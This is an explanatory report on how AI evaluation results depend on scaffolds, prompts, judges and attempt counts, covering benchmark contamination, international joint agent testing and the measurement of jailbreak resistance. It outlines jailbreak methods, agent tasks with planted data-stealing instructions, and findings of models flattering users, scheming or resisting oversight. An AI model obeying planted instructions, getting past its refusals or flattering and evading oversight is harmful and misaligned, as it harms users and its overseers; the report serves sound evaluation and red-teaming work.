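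Even the programming interface through which the software sends requests to the model can affect scores. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported scoring 23 points higher on tau-bench with its own interface than with a standard one that most providers support. Tau-bench tests how agents deal with simulated customers and needs a second model to play the customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of that model can affect scores, as can the choice of a judge model in other tests.

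Epoch AI found that an open model's results also depend on which company runs it. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model got the same score at all three levels. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which makes the providers look worse than they would in its normal tests. But a tester who didn't look at the individual answers might blame the model for problems the provider caused.

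### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Most of those scaffold measurements come from a benchmark that leading testers no longer rely on. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recall details of the published solutions from their training, sometimes word for word.

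Later scores fit that finding. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 in first place with 97.0%, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The benchmark's maintainers have repaired some tasks, and newer models may be better at guessing what a test checks for, but memorization very likely played a part.

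Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and doesn't run it on new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still shows results, under the label "Flawed".

OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The coding results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement include neither benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Pro also varied with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The paper notes that researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real progress between models.

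### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold, at least on some tests. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The differences were largest on 63 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. The table shows what percentage of the tasks each of three models completed.

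| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 11.1 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 28.6 |
| Claude Code or Codex | 49.2 | 55.6 | Not tested |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. With only 63 tasks, an 8-point lead is just five tasks and could easily be chance, but the 30-point gap is too large for that. The 38-point change between the two scaffolds is about three times its standard error, so the scaffold very probably changed how the two models compare. Li and colleagues picked this contrast as an especially clear one, so a repeat of the experiment might well show a smaller change.

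The records of the runs show what went wrong. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was trying to edit a file but kept leaving out the new content. On a payments system task, Kimi worked out a design and then made this mistake four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

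PI has a different weakness. It sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung until the end because a final command never finished. GPT did well with PI because it usually set its own time limits. In both cases, a small design decision in the scaffold made tasks fail after mistakes that were recoverable.

Other studies found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. However, one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, though some of that difference may come from how each one counts tokens.

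Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions and stopped every run after 15 minutes. Li and colleagues kept each scaffold's own instructions and allowed up to eight hours per task on Terminal-Bench 4. Some of the effect Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from differences in instructions. Longer runs also give a scaffold more chances to improve or worsen the result.

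Long tasks don't always produce large differences, though. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks in three scaffold settings, and the models ranked in the same order in each setting. Each model's best score out of three attempts changed by at most 0.035 across settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the best score hides occasional runs that a scaffold ruins, and the average of the three attempts changed more, by up to 0.055.

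Small samples also exaggerate some of the reported effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on tau-bench fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the researchers changed one scaffold setting. The difference was four tasks out of 15, and repeating a run with the same settings could change the result by two tasks.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Epoch AI thinks they matter most for weaker models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. By one measure of success, stronger models varied much less between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's strength and its variation. When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is close to no relationship.

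### One fixed scaffold or each model's best

Testers therefore have to choose between running every model in the same scaffold and looking for the scaffold in which each model does best.

Vals AI takes the first approach and gives nearly every model the same minimal scaffold, with a single tool for typing commands. It concedes that better scaffolds may exist for particular models, but it wants a fair comparison. If two models score differently on the same tasks in the same scaffold, the difference can't be due to one developer having written better software around its model.

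A custom scaffold can also supply part of the solution. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game in a hand-built scaffold, and 0% on a game that was new to it. Most of the skill behind the first score evidently came from the people who built the scaffold.

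The counterargument is that a fixed scaffold can hide what a model can do. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds in September 2026. The Standard scaffold is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

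The hand-built scaffold and the Provider Adapter both raised scores greatly, but for different reasons. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, uses documented features that any developer can switch on. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is therefore good evidence of what the model can do when it remembers its own reasoning, whereas the 97.1% for Opus 4.6 is poor evidence of what that model could do on another game.

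Neither figure is misleading if readers know which scaffold produced it. But OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote said that Astra had run in OpenAI's own scaffold with two changed settings, and TNW found that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold, which is still a huge improvement over Sol, but about 37 points of the gap in OpenAI's table came from the change of software. Many news reports, including TNW's own, repeated the table's comparison without the footnote.

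Fixed scaffolds also have a weakness for ranking, because the choice of scaffold can favour one model. On Terminal-Bench 4, a leaderboard that used PI would put GPT-6 Astra far ahead of Claude Opus 5, while one that used OpenHands would put Claude slightly ahead. Both would be fair in the sense that every model had the same tools. Running several fixed scaffolds and publishing each ranking would show whether the order depends on the scaffold.

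A ranking of models still needs a fixed scaffold, because score differences reflect the models alone only when everything else is the same. The exception is when buyers are choosing between finished products such as Claude Code and Codex. They will use the model and scaffold together, so they should compare the combinations.

A safety test, by contrast, has to establish whether anyone who gets hold of a model could use it to do something dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice tells testers to match the skill of criminals, who can choose their own scaffold. Suppose a company had to add safeguards to any model that completed at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If Kimi K3 did as well on those tasks as on Terminal-Bench 4, a company that tested it in OpenHands would record 11% and add no safeguards, even though an attacker using openJiuwen would get 29%.

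A company that overestimates a model's capabilities spends money on safeguards it didn't need, but one that underestimates them releases something dangerous without the safeguards it needed. This is a reason to try several scaffolds and act on the highest credible score.

A company's own product may not be the scaffold that gives its model the highest score. Li and colleagues found that Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of their three benchmarks, while Claude Code was best for Claude Opus 5 on two of them. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI recorded 82.6% for GPT-5.5 with a minimal scaffold and 76.4% with Codex.

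Safeguards further complicate the choice of which score to use. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but when a safety filter blocks Fable 5, a weaker model takes over. In a table from R&D World (2026), Fable 5 scores 84.3% on an older version of Terminal-Bench and Mythos 5 scores 88.0%. The lower score is the right one for a customer who will use Fable 5 with its filter, but the higher score is more relevant to a safety test because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

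Picking the best score biases the result upward. If a model had a true success rate of 50% in each of five scaffolds, and chance affected each run independently, the best of its five scores on 63 tasks would be about 7 percentage points too high on average. Testers can accept this in a safety test, because an overestimate errs on the side of caution. In a ranking, it would reward the company that tried the most scaffolds. Testers can avoid the bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, as *Harness-Bench* did when it estimated how much a model gains from having its own scaffold.

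Even then, the best known score is only a lower limit on what a model can do. TNW mentions that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels when run in a scaffold built by Nvidia. Anyone who had used the 30.2% to judge what Opus 5 could do with help would have greatly underestimated it, although much of the improvement may be due to Nvidia's engineers.

### What reporting both would take

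Several organisations already publish both kinds of result. ARC Prize has promised to show Standard and Provider Adapter scores on its leaderboard, clearly labelled. SWE-bench has a full leaderboard for any system and a separate one that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold. In February 2026, Epoch AI added results from Claude Code and Codex to those from its own simple scaffold.

Labels help only if people compare scores with the same label. A launch table could have one column for the fixed scaffold and one for the best scaffold found, with a cell left empty where nobody has run the test. In OpenAI's table, Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% would have gone in the first column, where readers could compare them directly, and Astra's 99.9% would have gone in the second.

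The second run costs money, which a large AI company can easily afford but a university group often can't. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best Standard result and about $19,000 on its best Provider Adapter result. Testing all six levels of reasoning cost about $240,000 in the Standard scaffold and $118,000 in the Provider Adapter. Developers know their models best, so it would make sense for them to pay for the search for the best scaffold and for independent testers to run the fixed one. Someone outside the company would still have to check that the developer had searched properly, because a company has little reason to look hard for a score that would oblige it to add safeguards.

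Anyone who wants to repeat a result also needs to know the scaffold and its version, the prompt, the tools, the limits on time and tokens, the number of attempts, the interface and the provider. Testers also have to state which tasks they left out and how they counted errors and refusals. Counting refusals differently can matter as much as changing the scaffold. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with help from two weaker models when it refused a request. When Vals AI counted every task that needed this help as a failure, the score fell to 79.0%.

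Testers can check their own software by first trying to reproduce a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and reproduced the score OpenAI had reported. If the scores had differed, the center would have known to look for a fault in its setup before testing other companies' models.

Published scores also need a record of changes. TNW reports that after GPT-6 Astra launched, Fortune compared saved copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five figures. One of them, a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the scaffold, the model version and the run. That may explain some of the changes, but readers of the page could not tell which.

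Epoch AI handled a similar change better. When it upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup its own version number, retested the most important models and removed the older results from the main graph, so that nobody would mistake the higher scores for progress in the models.

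## Government institutes testing the same model

When two testers get different scores for the same model, they have to compare notes to find out why. Government institutes have set out to do this since 2024 through a network whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

### Three institutes and Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download. They chose old tests on which good models already scored close to the maximum, because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama. They wrote down their settings, met every week and used two software packages, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

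All three ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before correction (%) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction (%) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

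The institutes set up GSM8K in almost the same way. Each gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason before answering, and Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The three teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how the software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write.

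Suppose the model is working out how many pencils are in 6 boxes of 7. If the limit cuts it off after "6 × 7", a program that takes the last number as the answer will record 7. If the model finishes with "so there are 42 pencils", a program that only reads a number at the very end of the text may record nothing. The same kinds of fault lowered the fictional company Alder's score by 11 points. If Singapore ran all 1,319 questions in the standard test set, the correction added about 83 right answers.

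The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the US score. The network gave margins of error of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match one standard error for 1,319 questions. The remaining gap is therefore about two standard errors and may be real. The UK used different solved examples, which could explain the gap.

SQuAD2.0 scores depend on wording as well as knowledge. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that are right, with recall, the share of the right words that the model gave. If the right answer is "Lake Victoria" and the model writes "Lake Victoria in Uganda", recall is 100% but precision is only 50%, and the answer scores

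2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The model loses a third of the marks for being chatty, which a firm instruction could have prevented.

The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore's also gave basic instructions but added four solved examples, and the model scored 4.2 points higher. The US institute gave no examples, but it had the model reason before answering, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The model scored 9.4 points higher than in the UK test. Because the US institute changed several things at once, it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each one helped.

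The institutes could remove most of the GSM8K gap because they agreed on what the software should have recorded. Nobody intended to measure how well Llama does arithmetic when interrupted, and anyone who reads a transcript in which the model reaches 42 can see that it solved the problem.

On SQuAD2.0, the gap would have remained even if the software had scored every answer perfectly, because the model wrote different answers to different prompts. The UK's 73.3 is probably about what someone asking a plain question would get, and the US's 82.7 is closer to what a skilled user could get. Debugging can't remove that difference, so the testers have to disclose which of the two they measured. The network also suggested reporting the spread of scores across several prompting methods. A buyer who saw a range of 73 to 83 for Llama would know that a rival model with a single score of 78 might be better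 or worse.

Singapore might never have found its error alone, since 89.9% is a believable score. The disagreement gave the teams a reason to look.

### Agents in nine languages

Only the US tested Llama in other languages, and it gave the model reasoning examples in English throughout. The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The US was not among the nine members that took part, although the exercise used the US version of one benchmark.

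*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained an instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to carry out unsafely, such as when a list of posts to publish included a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could harm anyone.

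People then marked each run as a pass or a fail. Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. Model B, a smaller open one, passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. The best rates in the network's previous exercise, which tested conversations, were about 99%. The tasks and models were different, so this is only a hint that models are less safe as agents.

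The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task by leaking a password or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. Two models with the same 46% pass rate could therefore pose very different dangers.

Two other models, C and D, judged the same runs. Model C disagreed with the human markers about 23% of the time and Model D about 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account from the UK's AI Security Institute. The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers. In one task, the user wanted to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges rated the request harmless. Some agents started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which people marked as a fail and some judges marked as a pass.

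These disagreement rates are worse than they look. People passed only about 35% of all runs, so a judge that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Model D's disagreement rate was only about seven points lower. If Model D was more lenient than people in every disagreement, it would produce a pass rate of 63%, compared with 35% from people. A company that used Model D as its judge could therefore look much safer than a rival that used human judges.

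The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, or to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some markers insisted on a pass or a fail, while others more readily wrote that they couldn't tell. Under the report's formula, a run that nobody can judge still counts in the total. If one team marked 15 of its 156 runs that way and another team would have passed those 15, their pass rates would differ by almost 10 points.

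Translation caused further problems because the testers also had to translate parts of the tools. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent will look for a person who isn't listed. The teams checked for such mistakes by hand but could not test every translated function. Differences in results between languages may therefore partly reflect the translations.

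### Shared settings and shared bugs

The UK led a separate part of the exercise, on hacking, in which it, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 119 tasks from two benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, which Seah and colleagues found somewhat unexpected after the pilot's warning about small details. UK AISI cautions that the exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power, so it could have missed moderate effects.

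Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. This result is a poor guide for stronger models, which in 2026 kept improving on a simulated network attack when given more tokens, up to 100 million. UK AISI recommends that testers check before each test where more tokens stop helping, instead of copying a limit from an earlier one.

Model E's average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. This is probably because Model F had two additional settings that restricted it to its most probable next tokens, so a higher temperature could hurt its performance less. The testers had agreed on a temperature, but the same temperature affected the two models differently. In its shorter account, UK AISI names Model F as the sensitive one, apparently by mistake, since this contradicts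 the figures in the full report.

The transcripts also revealed faults in the test environment. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this ruined four of ten attempts. More capable models would probably have worked around such problems.

Comparing scores exposed Singapore's error in the pilot, but it would not have caught this one. If three institutes run the same faulty task in the same way, they will all get the same score, and it will be too low. Somebody has to read the failed runs to find this kind of error.

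### Matching scores and varying prompts

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and published its first guidance, which it completed around a meeting in Seoul. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is mainly for outside evaluators. Its most important rule, which also applied to Alder and Birch, is that scoring should always match, while prompts and settings may vary with the purpose of the test. The dispute over whether to use a fixed scaffold or each model's best scaffold is about the same choice.

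In the pilot, this rule would have required Singapore to fix how its software read the answers. It would have allowed all three SQuAD2.0 prompts, as long as each institute explained what it wanted to learn.

Under this rule, length limits may vary because they affect how the model produces its answer, but they helped cause the GSM8K error. Other recommendations cover this gap by advising testers to start with small trial runs, read transcripts, compare their results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

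Using the same judge model for everyone isn't enough to make scores comparable either. Model C's judgments differed from people's on 15% of tasks in one language and 36% in another, even though its instructions were meant to be the same. The guidance therefore tells testers to check a judge against human markers on a representative sample. For a multilingual test, that sample would have to include every language.

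Like *Harness-Bench*, the guidance separates the tasks used for tuning from those used for the final score. It suggests two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This split makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 500 tasks would leave only 100 to 150 for it, and for a model that scores around 50%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large benchmark could tune on a much smaller share.

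It also asks testers to keep the complete logs, including the judge model's, along with the code and settings. Two institutes could use these records to trace a gap like the one on GSM8K months later, which they could not do from a published average alone.

Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft for comment in January 2026 and does not seem to have finalized. It is voluntary and addresses developers, companies that use AI, and outside testers. The network took three aims from it: comparable results, realistic conditions, and reasonable costs. These aims can conflict, because a prompt that resembles one company's real use may be useless for comparing its results with another company's.

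The two documents' agreement is weak evidence that independent experts reached the same view, because the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of the work of NIST's own AI centre, including the draft (NIST, 2026).

### Tests outside the guidance

The network's document covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out agent tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, open-world evaluations, and uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results.

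The omitted tests provide most of the evidence companies need for their capability thresholds. The simulated attack on a computer network is an agent test, and Anthropic's biology trials are uplift studies. A company could follow the network's guidance on every multiple-choice exam and still choose its own methods for the tests that determine whether a model needs stronger protections.

The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that scaffolds, reliability and isolated test environments need separate treatment. It refers readers to the NIST draft, which covers agent systems and has a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST has also released a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses.) Safeguard tests are harder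 to standardise in public because their methods could also help attackers.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In a joint exercise in the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both also included their own models for comparison.

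Anthropic used simulated situations to look for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests. Nearly all the models from both companies flattered users to some degree.

OpenAI tested whether models obeyed the right instructions, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, invented facts or schemed. The Claude models did well at following the developer's instructions over conflicting user requests. They resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

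The exercise was useful because a company's own tests tend to look for problems it already knows about. Anthropic and OpenAI each published criticism of the other's models that the other's customers could read. Each set of tests included models from both companies, which also allowed some comparison between the two.

A score on Anthropic's tests can't be converted into a score on OpenAI's, because the tests covered different behaviour, with different prompts and different rules for success. Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which could affect those models' scores. A model may score higher if it was trained to avoid the problems being tested, or lower if the test was built around its known weaknesses.

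The same test can rank two models in opposite orders, depending on how it is scored. Suppose a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 15 correctly and gets 15 wrong, while a bolder one declines 10, answers 45 correctly and gets 45 wrong. The cautious model ranks higher if the score counts mistakes, and the bolder one ranks higher if it counts right answers. If the two models come from different companies and each company chooses the rule that reflects its own priorities, each can rank its own model first.

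Anthropic and OpenAI both measured how models respond to people who want to misuse them, but they used different harmful requests and different ways of deciding whether a model had complied. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o and OpenAI's criticism of the Claude models therefore can't be combined into one ranking. To put their results on a common scale, the companies would have had to run at least one identical test on the same models, agree on how to score it and exchange their logs, as the three institutes did with GSM8K.

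## Scores for resistance to misuse, and the MLCommons attempt to fix the method

Companies often give a percentage to show that a model resists misuse. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly more robust", citing internal and external tests.

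If OpenAI tested both models in the same way, Astra improved on that set of requests. But nobody can compare the 91.5% with a figure from Anthropic or Google, because each company chooses its own requests, the number of attempts, and the rule or judge model used to decide what counts as a failure.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests on which the model failed, so a lower number means a safer model.

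### Requests, attempts and judges

The requests in a misuse test may not be harmful, and a model that sensibly answers harmless ones looks unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at a public set of 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, the researchers thought that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

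The number of attempts matters because many studies count a request as a failure if any attempt at it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. The developers of one jailbreak method drew 392 responses per request with their own method but only one with a rival method, then reported success rates of 89% for theirs and 31% for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

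Judges make two kinds of error. They miss real failures, and they raise false alarms about safe responses. If a model truly fails a share *a* of the time, and the judge catches a share *d* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe responses, the measured rate is

*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet its results show failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if the judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, but flags 90% and 30% for the second model. Similarly, in practice, two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

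### From 96.0% to 2.7%

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge can affect scores. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time, and scored the results in three ways. The scores differed most for a method that uses machine translation.

| Judge | What counts as a failure of the model | Translation method (%) | Average of all eight methods (%) |
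|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The response contains none of the listed refusal phrases | 96.0 | 68.3 |
| Trained classifier | The response gets a risk score above 0.5 | 62.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3, a language model | The response isn't a refusal, and is specific and convincing enough | 2.7 | 26.8 |

The translation method ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read the 50 responses from one model that went to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a failure because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help anyone carry out the request.

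The judges' standards may not explain the whole gap. The study says that all three judged the same set of responses, but its records don't fully show which ones each judge received. Keyword matching also needed only one of four responses to pass, while a separate program picked a single response for the classifier. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate. Qwen3 also wasn't always the strictest judge, since another method scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3.

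The ranking of two jailbreak methods on one model reversed when both were allowed the same number of responses per request. At first, a method called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both were allowed five, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The second comparison is fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because rewriting was also cut from five separate starting points to one.

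Nguyen and colleagues then gave Llama 2 the 50 requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. With one response per request, none of the judges flagged a failure. With 100 responses per request, keyword matching flagged at least one failure for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and Qwen3 for 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave a figure of about 42%. A model that refuses a request once may therefore not refuse it every time.

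Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would report a failure on about 39.5% of requests after 50 responses to each, even if every response was safe. Two of the three models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

Jailbreak methods also come in variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compares the best single variant of a method with all its tested variants together. Across two families of methods and three models, the success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower when only the best variant was counted. A company that tests only one variant could report a much lower attack success rate than a company that tests them all.

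### Six judges against human labels

A shared judge should be a good one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common evaluators with human labels on two sets of responses. The first set had 400 responses, each labelled by three people. The second had 330 and left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Five of the evaluators need a language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own trained classifier.

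The JADES evaluator agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench was third. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict from a language model, did worse, agreeing on 85.5% of the second set.

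That 85.5% is less impressive than it looks, because people labelled only 73 of the 330 responses as failures, and an evaluator that called everything safe would have scored 78%. The published rates imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85 responses, of which 55 were real failures and 30 were false alarms, and that it missed 18 failures. It would have reported a failure rate of 26%, close to the 22% found by human labelling, because the false alarms and misses largely cancelled out.

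These errors would not cancel out for a safer model, because false alarms would outnumber missed failures. If only 5% of equally difficult responses were real failures, the same error rates would produce a reported failure rate of about 15%. Even with JADES, it would be about 8%.

JADES may have had an advantage on the first set of responses, because its developers created that set. But it also ranked first on the second set, which the developers of another evaluator, JailMeter, created, and this makes the result more convincing. Both sets are in English and fairly small. Mu also counted partial successes as failures of the model, so a company with a narrower definition of failure might prefer a different judge.

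### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has tried to fix the whole procedure. It started from AILuminate, a general safety benchmark with a written standard for what counts as a harmful response. The working group behind AILuminate had members from universities, civil society and companies including Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies version 1.4 of that standard to jailbreaks.

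The MLCommons benchmark tests every model on the same 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, first in plain wording and then altered by known jailbreak methods. Both rounds use the same settings and judge. The main result is the "resilience gap", the percentage of safe responses to the plain requests minus the percentage of safe responses to the altered ones. The benchmark counts individual responses, so extra attempts don't automatically raise the rate of unsafe responses.

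The judge is a group of language models that gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a response fails if either score is 2. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore fails, and a clear refusal gets 0 on both.

| Part of the benchmark | Public | Withheld |
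|---|---|---|
| Requests | The set of about 12,000 from which the 264 come | The altered versions |
| Jailbreak methods | Their broad categories | The specific methods and the code |
| Judge | The stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models, their instructions and the cut-offs |
| Results | Each model's grades and resilience gap; averages for each category | Each model's results by category |

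Maple and colleagues tested eight open models, picked mainly by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. This selection method stops testers from choosing models that suit their argument. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the altered ones, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that it averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones.

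Three of the larger models did better on the altered requests than on the plain ones. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their responses. Maple and colleagues say they can't yet tell which, so a small gap between the two scores is not good evidence of strong safeguards.

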